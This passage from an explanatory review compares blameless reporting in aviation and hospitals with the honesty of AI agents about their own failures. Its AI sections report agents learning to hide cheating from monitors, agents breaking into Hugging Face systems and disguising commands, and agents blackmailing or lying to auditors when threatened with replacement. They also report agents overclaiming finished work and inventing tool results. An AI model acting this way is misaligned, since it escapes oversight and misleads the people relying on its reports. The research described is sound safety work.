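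Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can re-run the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The first assumption often fails for agents that run on a commercial provider's servers, where repeated runs can differ, and Audita can then provide only statistical evidence. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed some responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else. When it had only a fixed log and the system could not be re-run, Audita was about as accurate as an ordinary language-model judge. The search time roughly doubles with each added act, reaching about a minute for 14 acts. Du and Chen offer the verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, and do not claim that it divides legal liability.

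### Credit for learning

Developers who train teams of AI agents face a similar problem, called credit assignment. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, but a team often gets only one reward for its joint result. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent then has trouble working out what its own actions contributed.

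An earlier solution, the difference reward, is the team's actual reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. The second reward has to be simulated or estimated, and it's often unclear what the default should be. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, needs no default action. It trains a separate network, called a critic, to predict the team's reward. It then compares the prediction for the agent's action with the average prediction for all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each, while keeping the other agents' actions fixed. In battles between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of its type.

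With language models, researchers can often run the alternative instead of predicting what would have happened. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, studied teams of agents that read only a shared written record. Their method, C3, goes back to one message, has the same agent write alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each. An alternative gets credit if it leads to better results than the others.

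To test C3, the researchers ranked alternative messages by their average results over 16 fresh runs. C3's ranking, based on four runs, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking, while a trained critic's ranking had a correlation of 0.29. Two separate 16-run rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to score higher. A two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with the best rival method.

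Such methods let agents learn from numbers too noisy for judging a single accident, because training can average the noise over many runs. Chen and colleagues checked whether two halves of their data ranked the alternatives for a team's opening message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents but only 0.01 in a chain of ten, where changing the opening message made little difference to the result. C3 also offers no guarantee when something outside the record affects what happens next, so an investigator re-running the deletion would need a copy of the database and of the hosting company's system as they were that day.

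Credit also differs from fault because COMA and C3 compare an agent with its own usual behaviour. Suppose losing the database scores −1, any other result scores 0, and asking first always saves the database. If an agent deletes without asking 10% of the time, its average score is −0.1, and a deletion gets a credit of −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9. If it deletes without asking 90% of the time, its average score is −0.9, and a deletion gets a credit of only −0.1.

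This makes sense in training, because the second agent receives a correction one-ninth as large nine times as often. It would be absurd as a measure of responsibility, because a mistake would count less the more habitual it was. A difference reward avoids this flaw if the default action is "ask first", but whoever chooses that default has already decided what the agent should have done.

### Which events enter the model

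Critics can object that a different model of the same events may give different numbers. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, accepts that the choice of model is partly subjective. In a standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model records only the throws, both children are causes and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records which rock hit, Billy is no longer a cause and Suzy's degree can rise to 1.

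The two delete commands work the same way. If the log shows that A's command arrived first, and the investigator leaves out B's because it had no effect, the degrees change from 1, 1/2 and 1/2 to 1, 1 and 0. The Shapley shares change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which triples agent A's share.

Better logs can settle that case, but investigators must still decide which conditions belong in the model. The deletion also required electricity, a working network and many other conditions. If the agent's developer persuaded an investigator to add six more necessary conditions to the original four, the agent's Shapley share would fall from 1/4 to 1/10. Its degree of responsibility would stay at 1, so degrees are harder to dilute in this way. However, they are not always stable. Halpern proves that adding variables can make an event alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being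 one, even if each addition preserves the relations already in the model.

A common remedy is to consider what is normal. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) count something as a cause only if the actual situation is compared with one that is at least as normal. A power cut would be less normal than working servers, so electricity does not count as a cause. Halpern shows that, under suitable assumptions about normality, adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more variables cannot make it a cause again.

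But people disagree about what is normal. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, a neighbour fails to water the flowers, and they die. Some philosophers call only the weather a cause, while others include the neighbour. Normality can depend on what usually happens and on morals, laws and company policies. A modeller might leave out the missing confirmation step if most hosting companies delete data immediately, but include it if industry rules require a warning. A judgment about fault would then help decide what counts as a cause.

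Halpern and Hitchcock reply that judgments about what caused a particular event are "the wrong place to look for objectivity". Once investigators have chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about how those variables affect one another. The choice of norms isn't arbitrary either, because people can give reasons for and against it, as lawyers do in court. Philosophers have also tried to limit the effect of the modeller's choices. Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* offers a theory whose verdicts don't change when someone removes an inessential variable.

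This reply works well for statements such as "If the agent had asked, the database would have survived." Investigators can test that claim and agree on it even if they disagree about what is normal. The reply works much less well for "The agent was 25% responsible", which also depends on which conditions to list, whether to count the company once or twice, and how to weight misconduct. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) allows that the number itself may have no meaning, but says that it can still rank events by their causal relevance. In the deleted-database example, the number cannot rank the four conditions because they all tie.

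## Whether freedom from blame makes reports more honest

Courts can hold an admission of fault against the person who makes it. Air accident investigations and blameless postmortems are meant to remove that risk because, as Allspaw argued at Etsy, people who fear punishment stop describing what they did. Protecting people might produce more reports, more truthful reports or fewer accidents. Most of the evidence is about the number of reports, which is the easiest of these to count. More reports aren't necessarily more truthful, because someone can report a mistake promptly and still leave out the embarrassing part.

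### Reporting schemes in aviation

In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else to report hazards and mistakes. An airline crash the year before had exposed how little safety information these groups shared, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to another agency, so it asked NASA, which cannot suspend a pilot's licence, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

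The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two kinds of protection. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people in a report and returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, without keeping a copy. The FAA does not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. Someone who has broken a rule can also escape the penalty if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the person broke the rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

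- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The FAA can therefore record a fault without punishing it. But none of the four conditions requires the report to be complete or accurate, and AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to obtain the waiver. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace has more reason to send the form than to explain the mistake fully. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it also makes their reports harder to check, because NASA can't ask the pilot questions once it has returned the name.

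Denmark is a better test of whether exposure discourages reporting, because its reporters lost their confidentiality and then regained it. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had halved from its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), a presentation by the authority. The law changed how public the reports were, so people may fear exposure as well as formal penalties.

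In 2001, the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting compulsory and stop prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Officials who disclose a report commit an offence, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains. Controllers can therefore report their own mistakes without being punished, but they break the law if they don't report them.

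Denmark's aviation authority said in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that reports about flights had risen by more than 75%. It received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type nobody had reported before. These reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway by mistake, and the authority and the companies involved took action.

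Part of the increase may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports were still at their 1998 level, half the 1996 level, just before the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 level. The authority introduced mandatory reporting, confidentiality and protection from prosecution together, so we cannot tell from its figures which of them contributed to the increase. It gave no figures for accidents before and after the change.

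A Dutch case, probably the one behind the fall in reports that Dekker cites, also suggests that prosecution discourages reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports then fell by 50%, according to Eurocontrol figures cited by the journalist Julian Moxon. If the prosecution caused the fall, the prospect of a trial was enough to deter people from reporting, even though the court imposed no penalty. But Eurocontrol was arguing against such prosecutions at the time, and the figure does not show whether people stopped reporting serious events or trivial ones.

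Dekker and Laursen conclude that every system that moved to confidentiality received far more reports, and that reports fell sharply or stopped when courts threatened to expose the people who had filed them. They infer that more reports mean more learning, which is plausible, but the additional reports could be repetitive or incomplete. The American government relied on a similar assumption when it protected safety information that airlines volunteer. The Federal Register (2001) cites a commission's view that people will not give the FAA information unless it can be protected.

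Both the American and the Danish schemes exclude accidents. If a report to ASRS describes one, NASA forwards it to the FAA and the accident investigators with the reporter's name still attached. Denmark's scheme covers only events that did not end in an accident or a serious incident. The evidence is therefore mostly about near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss or is likely to sue. In the deleted-database example, a similar scheme would protect an engineer who had almost lost the database, but not the one who lost it and cost the company $200,000.

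### What hospitals found

In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more detected drug errors where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. Edmondson, who studies organisations, had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her explanation that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

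Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake. It reports that managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Suppose a well-run unit makes 30 errors in a month and its staff report 90% of them, while a badly run unit makes 50 and its staff report 40%. The first unit records 27 errors and the second 20, so the safer unit looks more dangerous. Edmondson could not prove that her units differed in this way, because she studied only eight and the good managers had not been assigned at random. But she showed why nobody should read a low count as a sign of safety. A developer whose new model reports more mistakes than the old one faces the same problem, because the new model may be more honest or may make more mistakes.

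Hospitals have also tried being more open with patients. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating cases of harm, telling patients what had gone wrong and offering compensation when the care had been poor. In 2010 Kachalia and colleagues published a comparison of the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and monthly liability costs dropped by 59%. Claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. A stronger study in 2018 compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse.

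These studies measured claims and costs, not whether doctors told the whole truth. They suggest that a hospital can admit its errors without ruining itself. Unlike in a blameless postmortem, the hospital in the Michigan programme still pays when it is at fault, so openness there did not depend on freedom from liability.

Most American states have a law that stops patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a patient can't use "I'm sorry you are in pain" but can use "I'm sorry I cut the wrong vessel". Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested this with insurance data in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who do not regularly operate, and had no substantial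 effect on either for surgeons.

One possible reason is that an apology tells some patients about an error they would never have noticed. If so, the laws might have made doctors more honest without reducing lawsuits. The study counted claims and not apologies, so its data can't show whether this happened. The contrast with Michigan is still suggestive, since patients there also received an explanation and an offer of money.

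### How training can teach concealment

Training can affect an AI agent as punishment is supposed to affect people, even though the agent has no licence or career to protect. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a monitor catches an agent cheating, the agent will be caught less often. It may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* to work out which is more likely.

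In Hochberg's model, an agent receives tasks, some of which are impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that the task is impossible. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating unless the monitor detects it. If the monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with probability d_K, and hiding costs an extra c, a penalty makes hidden cheating pay better than open cheating whenever

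d_O − d_K > c.

Take some invented values. Honest work on a possible task costs 0.2, cheating costs 0.05 and hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. Before the developer introduces a penalty, open cheating pays 0.95, more than anything else. Afterwards, the average payoffs are:

| Action | Possible task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.80 | 0 |
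| Cheat openly | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The penalty makes honest work the agent's best option on possible tasks, but on impossible ones it leads the agent to hide its cheating. The developer then sees fewer alarms from the monitor and may think the problem has gone away.

A harsher penalty increases the advantage of hiding cheating over cheating openly. A large enough penalty can make all cheating unprofitable, but only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than it flags honest work. In Hochberg's main example, the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward for success. The developer cannot calculate the right fine from the monitor's alarms, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

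This argument applies even if the agent feels no fear. The controllers in Amsterdam presumably weighed the risk of prosecution, whereas training simply makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, developers penalised a model whenever a second model found signs of cheating in the first model's reasoning. After long training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed that it intended to.

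Penalties don't always have this effect. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models lost reward when a detector judged them deceptive. A model that passes the tests it can see but fails additional ones may have written code just to satisfy the visible tests. The two pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points in 72% of runs without a penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs as the penalty increased. In an Anthropic experiment, penalising blatant cheating during training stopped it. This fits the theoretical model, since blatant cheating is easy to detect, but nobody has yet tested Hochberg's exact thresholds in training a language model.

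The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why impossible tasks matter. The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. The agents also considered how to alter the record, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts. Investigators found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. This shows that agents may try to hide their actions when they expect someone to check, though Hochberg cautions that it does not show that training had taught them to do so.

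### Displeased users and threats of replacement

Users can also punish a model by giving it low ratings, though these affect later versions only if the developer trains on them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that models can become too agreeable when training relies heavily on users' preferences, and that some training data rewards a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty. Low ratings for admissions such as "I deleted the wrong file" could similarly train a model not to make them.

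Some programmers tell an AI agent that it will be replaced if it fails, although within a single session the threat is just more text for the model to respond to. In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) tested such threats on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, running each of nine debugging tasks five times. Threats made no significant difference. Prompts that expressed trust in the agent increased the average number of investigative steps from 27.6 to 48, and the number of problems found beyond those in the task description from 38.6 to 48.2.

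This is weak evidence that trust caused the improvement. WUJI wrote the trusting prompt, which also contained a five-step debugging method that may explain the improvement on its own. The paper's figures for an earlier experiment are also inconsistent, with 51 "hidden" problems out of a supposed total of 33. Finding more bugs also doesn't show greater honesty about having caused one.

The threat of withdrawal may matter more when concealment would help the model avoid it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which agents facing replacement or similar pressure used blackmail, leaked company information or lied to auditors. Those experiments put agents in unusual, deliberately stressful situations. But telling an agent "any more mistakes and we are switching to another product" gives it a reason to downplay its next mistake, whether or not it acts on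 that reason.

### Protecting the evidence

According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change the training reward for samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because doing so might teach models to evade the monitors. It also aims not to grade models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines cases where it did so by mistake. These policies resemble the FAA's promise not to use ASRS reports for punishment. OpenAI gives up a chance to correct the model directly in order to keep a source of evidence reliable.

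The disadvantage is that the bad behaviour is still rewarded. Hochberg prefers to remove the opportunity to gain from cheating, for example by stopping a coding agent from editing the tests that score it. Hidden cheating is then rewarded no more than open cheating. This is much like a blameless postmortem and has the same limit, because developers can fix only the weaknesses they find.

Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that it cannot do a task. In the invented example, suppose such a report earns 1. On an impossible task, reporting then earns more than hidden cheating, which earns 0.6. But if nobody checks the reports, the agent also earns 1 by calling a possible task impossible, and only 0.8 by doing it. If the developer checks half the reports and gives no reward for false ones, a false report earns 0.5 on average, so honest work is again the best choice.

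Too few checks encourage false reports, but too many can make hidden cheating more attractive when the agent is unsure whether a task is possible. When Hochberg simulated a network that used the same weights for all tasks, introducing the reward and the penalty at the same time often failed to establish honest reporting, while rewarding reports from the start of training established it in nearly all runs.

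### Confessions and self-report fine-tuning

In December 2025 OpenAI described a more direct form of protection. After answering a request, a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model received a second prompt for a "confession", which had to list the instructions the model should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and anything uncertain. A separate judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the original answer.

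In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare rewarding a model for confessing to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real offender, the model keeps what it gained from the offence and also gets a reward for confessing. This is more generous than the FAA's policy, which doesn't waive penalties for deliberate violations.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission that the model can support with evidence should convince the judge more often.

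OpenAI tested the idea with writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit this by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Although the same judge scored the confessions, the model's confessions came to report nearly all of these failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions *and* did not confess averaged 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess could be much higher. If a model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

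Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a later round of training. After the training, the model was more likely to state clearly that it had misbehaved, whereas before it had more often said that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit, a motive that an investigator would particularly want to know.

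The training may not have made the model more honest. OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, not from an attempt to mislead. The training may instead have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly and commit to a conclusion. That would still be useful, but it would not show that freedom from punishment led the model to reveal something it would otherwise have hidden. Testing that requires a model that lies before the training.

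Li and colleagues came closer to such a test. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks, each with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to book every flight with American Airlines even though other airlines were far cheaper. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address.

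| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that there was a secret objective (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective that questioning recovered | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |
| Following system instructions that conflict with the user's | 72% | 61% |

The original model denied having a secret objective every time. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, though nothing in its training had mentioned secret objectives, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was no secret. The researchers learned more by starting with a multiple-choice question and moving on to open ones than by opening with "What is your secret objective?", which led to more denials.

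The experiment's results may not apply to habits that a model acquires in training, because the researchers wrote the secret objectives into the model's instructions. Those instructions also told the model to keep the secret, so some of the improvement may come from the model becoming less obedient. Fine-tuning did not stop the model from pursuing the objectives.

More surprisingly, the model admitted to what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had done it. It completed the objectives in 45–100% of runs, depending on the task. An investigator who read "I was secretly sharing the user's location" would still have to find out whether the model had shared any location.

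The researchers also had to teach the model to give wrong answers before it could learn to admit them. When they trained it only to admit errors they had written for it, questioning no longer recovered any details. In a further test with hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, the effect mostly disappeared if they trained the model to give the correct verdict on its answers. Much of it returned if the model said what it believed. Honesty in this sense means reporting one's beliefs, so a model can honestly give a wrong account of its part in a failure.

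### False admissions and the need for logs

Rewarding admissions risks producing false ones. OpenAI reduces this risk by rewarding confessions for accuracy rather than for admitting guilt. But its judge has no list of what the model actually did wrong, which Barak and colleagues consider an advantage because the method can then run on ordinary tasks. They also argue that a specific admission is easy to verify. That is true of "I put false word counts after the sentences", but a sweeping admission such as "I violated every principle I was given", which is roughly what the PocketOS agent wrote, is harder to check, even though it sounds more contrite.

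A good lie detector would help, but none exists. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide things and checked that each model's reasoning contradicted what it told users. One model, for example, assumed every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested four detectors, scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two earlier methods scored 0.52 and 0.50, and their own new method scored 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Such detectors might help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't certify that an account is honest.

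Records of what an agent did are much better evidence than its own account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A log of opened files would reveal the gap, whatever the agent believed, but the agent must not be able to alter the log. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed in July had affected the logs its own monitors use.

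Many false reports may have little to do with avoiding punishment. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose software tools had failed made up a result, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. When the researchers added one sentence to the agents' instructions giving them a way to mark the failure, dishonest reports fell about tenfold, although nobody had promised the agents any protection. None of the nine sets of standard instructions the researchers audited told agents what to do when a tool failed.

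*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates the report differently, by giving models the record of a task that has already failed and varying only the instructions for describing it. Models asked for a structured account tied to the evidence made far fewer unsupported claims, and most of their responses remained useful. For ordinary failures, a form with spaces for "what failed" and "how I know" may help more than a reassuring tone.

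In the deleted-database example, a developer could reward the agent's account only for matching the hosting company's log and the agent's own recorded reasoning. The agent would lose reward for leaving out the mismatched name, and just as much for claiming to have ignored three warnings when the record contained one. That exaggeration would make the agent's fault seem greater and the missing confirmation step less important, even if it looked candid. The records might still not show how the agent interpreted the mismatch, so that part of its account would remain uncertain.

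### Developers' written rules

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should take ownership of its mistakes, care about the consequences and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. It also says Claude should act like a conscientious professional who is honest about what they did, what they did not do and what they got wrong. This is close to accountability without blame, since Claude is expected to explain its mistakes and try to improve but is discouraged from condemning itself.

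OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The passage on "execution errors" in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is more about prevention. A model should control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. It should also ask clarifying questions when an action depends on what the user wants. An agent that followed this advice would have asked about the mismatched name and avoided the failure.

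Written rules encourage honest reports only as far as the rewards support them. Reed describes a company that promised blameless postmortems while a senior vice president interrogated staff every week. A model is in a similar position if its written rules favour candour but its graders reward the appearance of success. According to Hochberg, OpenAI responded to the July incident by expanding its graders, so that a model also earns reward when it recognises that a task is faulty, asks for clarification or stops without doing harm. Such a grader could reward an agent that stopped at the wrong database name and asked the engineer, even though the clean-up would be unfinished.

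## How accurately AI systems judge their own part in a failure

An honest AI agent can still blame the wrong party. It may overlook the step that caused the failure, or mistake a later symptom for the original error. Promising not to punish the agent, or rewarding it for candour, does little to prevent these mistakes. The value of a self-report therefore also depends on how good the agent is at failure attribution, the task of identifying which party and which step caused a failure.

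### Finding the decisive error

In most research on failure attribution, a model judges failures it took no part in. The standard test, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It uses logs from 127 teams of AI agents that had failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled 184 failures, naming the agent responsible and the step where it made its "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, the earliest counted. The experts identified these errors from the logs, without re-running the tasks.

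This is the but-for test, applied only to mistakes, with a tie-break that selects the earliest one. The tie-break makes scoring easy but can leave out the worst conduct. In the deleted-database example, the answer would be the engineer's handing over of an over-broad credential, if that was a mistake, because it came first. The answer would leave out the agent's decision to go ahead despite the wrong name.

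The human experts also found the labelling hard. They spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels, which they then discussed until they agreed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that a failure often has no single step that deserves the label, so some answers marked wrong on this test may be defensible.

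Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model search the logs. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Later methods and newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reported these results in August 2026 for Claude Opus 5:

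| | Teams that an algorithm assembled | A team that people designed |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right agent | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Named the right step | 55.2% | 29.3% |

In this method, the model first maps which later steps in the log reused the output of earlier ones. It then works backwards from the failure, and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. When the same model read the raw log in one go, it found the right step 46.4% and 22.4% of the time on the two kinds of team. Layout made a bigger difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Grouping each agent's consecutive steps together raised its score on the first kind of team from 20.6% to 48.4%, though this added no information.

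The human-designed team's failures are harder to diagnose partly because its logs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the others. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) explain in *CoLFA* that the steps that produced an error may be far apart, with other agents' work in between, and that agents repeat and reword one another's content. A wrong claim can therefore appear in many steps that only passed it on.

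*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Any agent that repeated "Quincy" was wrong, but only one had introduced the error. The paper's method checks selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. Averaged over five sets of failures, it named the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%, and it had the best average of the eight methods compared.

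That average combines very different results. On failures of a system called Magentic-One, the method found the right step 80.9% of the time when researchers had inserted the mistakes, but only 31.0% of the time when the system had failed on its own. The length of the run explains part of the difference, since accuracy on the inserted mistakes fell to 56.1% when the agents had taken more than seven steps.

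The inserted mistakes may also be easy to spot. They come from Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers put one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This establishes which step caused the failure, but the inserted text can look out of place. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from the two systems that record reasoning. Because the classifier never compared steps, it couldn't have been tracing how an error spread and must have been recognising something about the text itself.

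*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a system that compares the words and letter sequences in different steps. It located about 91% of the inserted errors but only 27% of the errors in a separate collection of naturally occurring failures. For a real failure with a long log, current accuracy is probably closer to 30% than to 80% or 90%.

Knowing how an agent erred is also more useful than knowing which one did. In the deleted-database example, the developer needs to know that the agent ignored a warning, not only that it deleted the database. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name both the faulty agent and its type of error. On Who&When, no model scored above 7.4 out of 100, though the strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer recent.

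### The same failure from two sides

All these tests put the model in an outsider's position. Psychologists have long argued that people explain a failure differently when they took part in it. In what they call the actor–observer asymmetry, people tend to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character. For example, someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while waiting colleagues suspect laziness.

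Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models do the same. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures and told it to leave the cause open. A timeout, for example, might come from a slow server or from a bad setting the agent chose. Half the accounts involved a human user and an agent, and the other half involved one agent that planned the work and another that carried it out.

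Each model then judged every account twice. The record was identical both times, but one prompt told the model that it was the agent involved and the other that it was an outside auditor. The model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own error, and an external one, such as vague instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model excused the agent only when playing it, and the percentage in which it blamed the agent in both roles:

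| Model | User and agent: excused only as actor | User and agent: blamed in both roles | Two agents: excused only as actor | Two agents: blamed in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 94 | 23 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 72 | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 79 | 23 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 83 | 31 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 74 | 25 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 51 | 29 | 32 |

Models sometimes change their answers at random, but random changes would go in both directions about equally often. The opposite change, in which a model blamed the agent only when playing it, occurred in 1–4% of the cases with a user and 3–10% of those with two agents. Playing the agent therefore seems to make most models more likely to excuse it. GPT-5.1 may be an exception in the cases with a user, where it changed its answer five times in one direction and once in the other, which is too few to tell.

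GPT-5.1 had a different problem in those cases. It blamed the agent in both roles 94 times out of 100 and never blamed the user or the circumstances in both. The accounts are supposed to have no correct answer, so no single verdict can be wrong. They may also make the agent look more at fault, because every other model blamed it in both roles at least half the time. But a model that reaches the same verdict in nearly every open case is making little use of the details.

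When playing the agent, GPT-5.1 blamed itself in 95 of the 100 cases with a user and only 45 of those with another agent. The two sets contain different failures, so the comparison isn't clean. The gap would fit a habit of deferring to users but not to other agents, which training on users' ratings might encourage. Li and colleagues did not test that explanation, and say only that the pattern merits further investigation.

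This habit makes a model's admission of fault less informative. Jer Crane treated the PocketOS agent's written admission as testimony, but if a model takes the blame in 95 out of 100 open cases, an investigator can learn almost nothing from its admission about what the user contributed. The model would probably have written the same thing whether or not the user was partly at fault.

### Training a model to give one verdict

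Li and colleagues also tried to train the asymmetry out of a model. This required failures with known causes, so they used a two-stage task in which a program fetches documents and an agent answers a question from them. The cause of a failure was external if the documents lacked the necessary facts, and internal if the documents contained them but the agent still answered incorrectly.

GPT-5.1 wrote worked examples in three steps. Each example started with a reaction that suits a role, such as a defensive agent complaining about missing documents, then checked that reaction against the documents and gave a verdict. For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote one example starting as a defensive agent and one starting as a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same verdict. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learned from these examples and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded following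 the three steps, reaching the correct verdict and giving the correct final answer.

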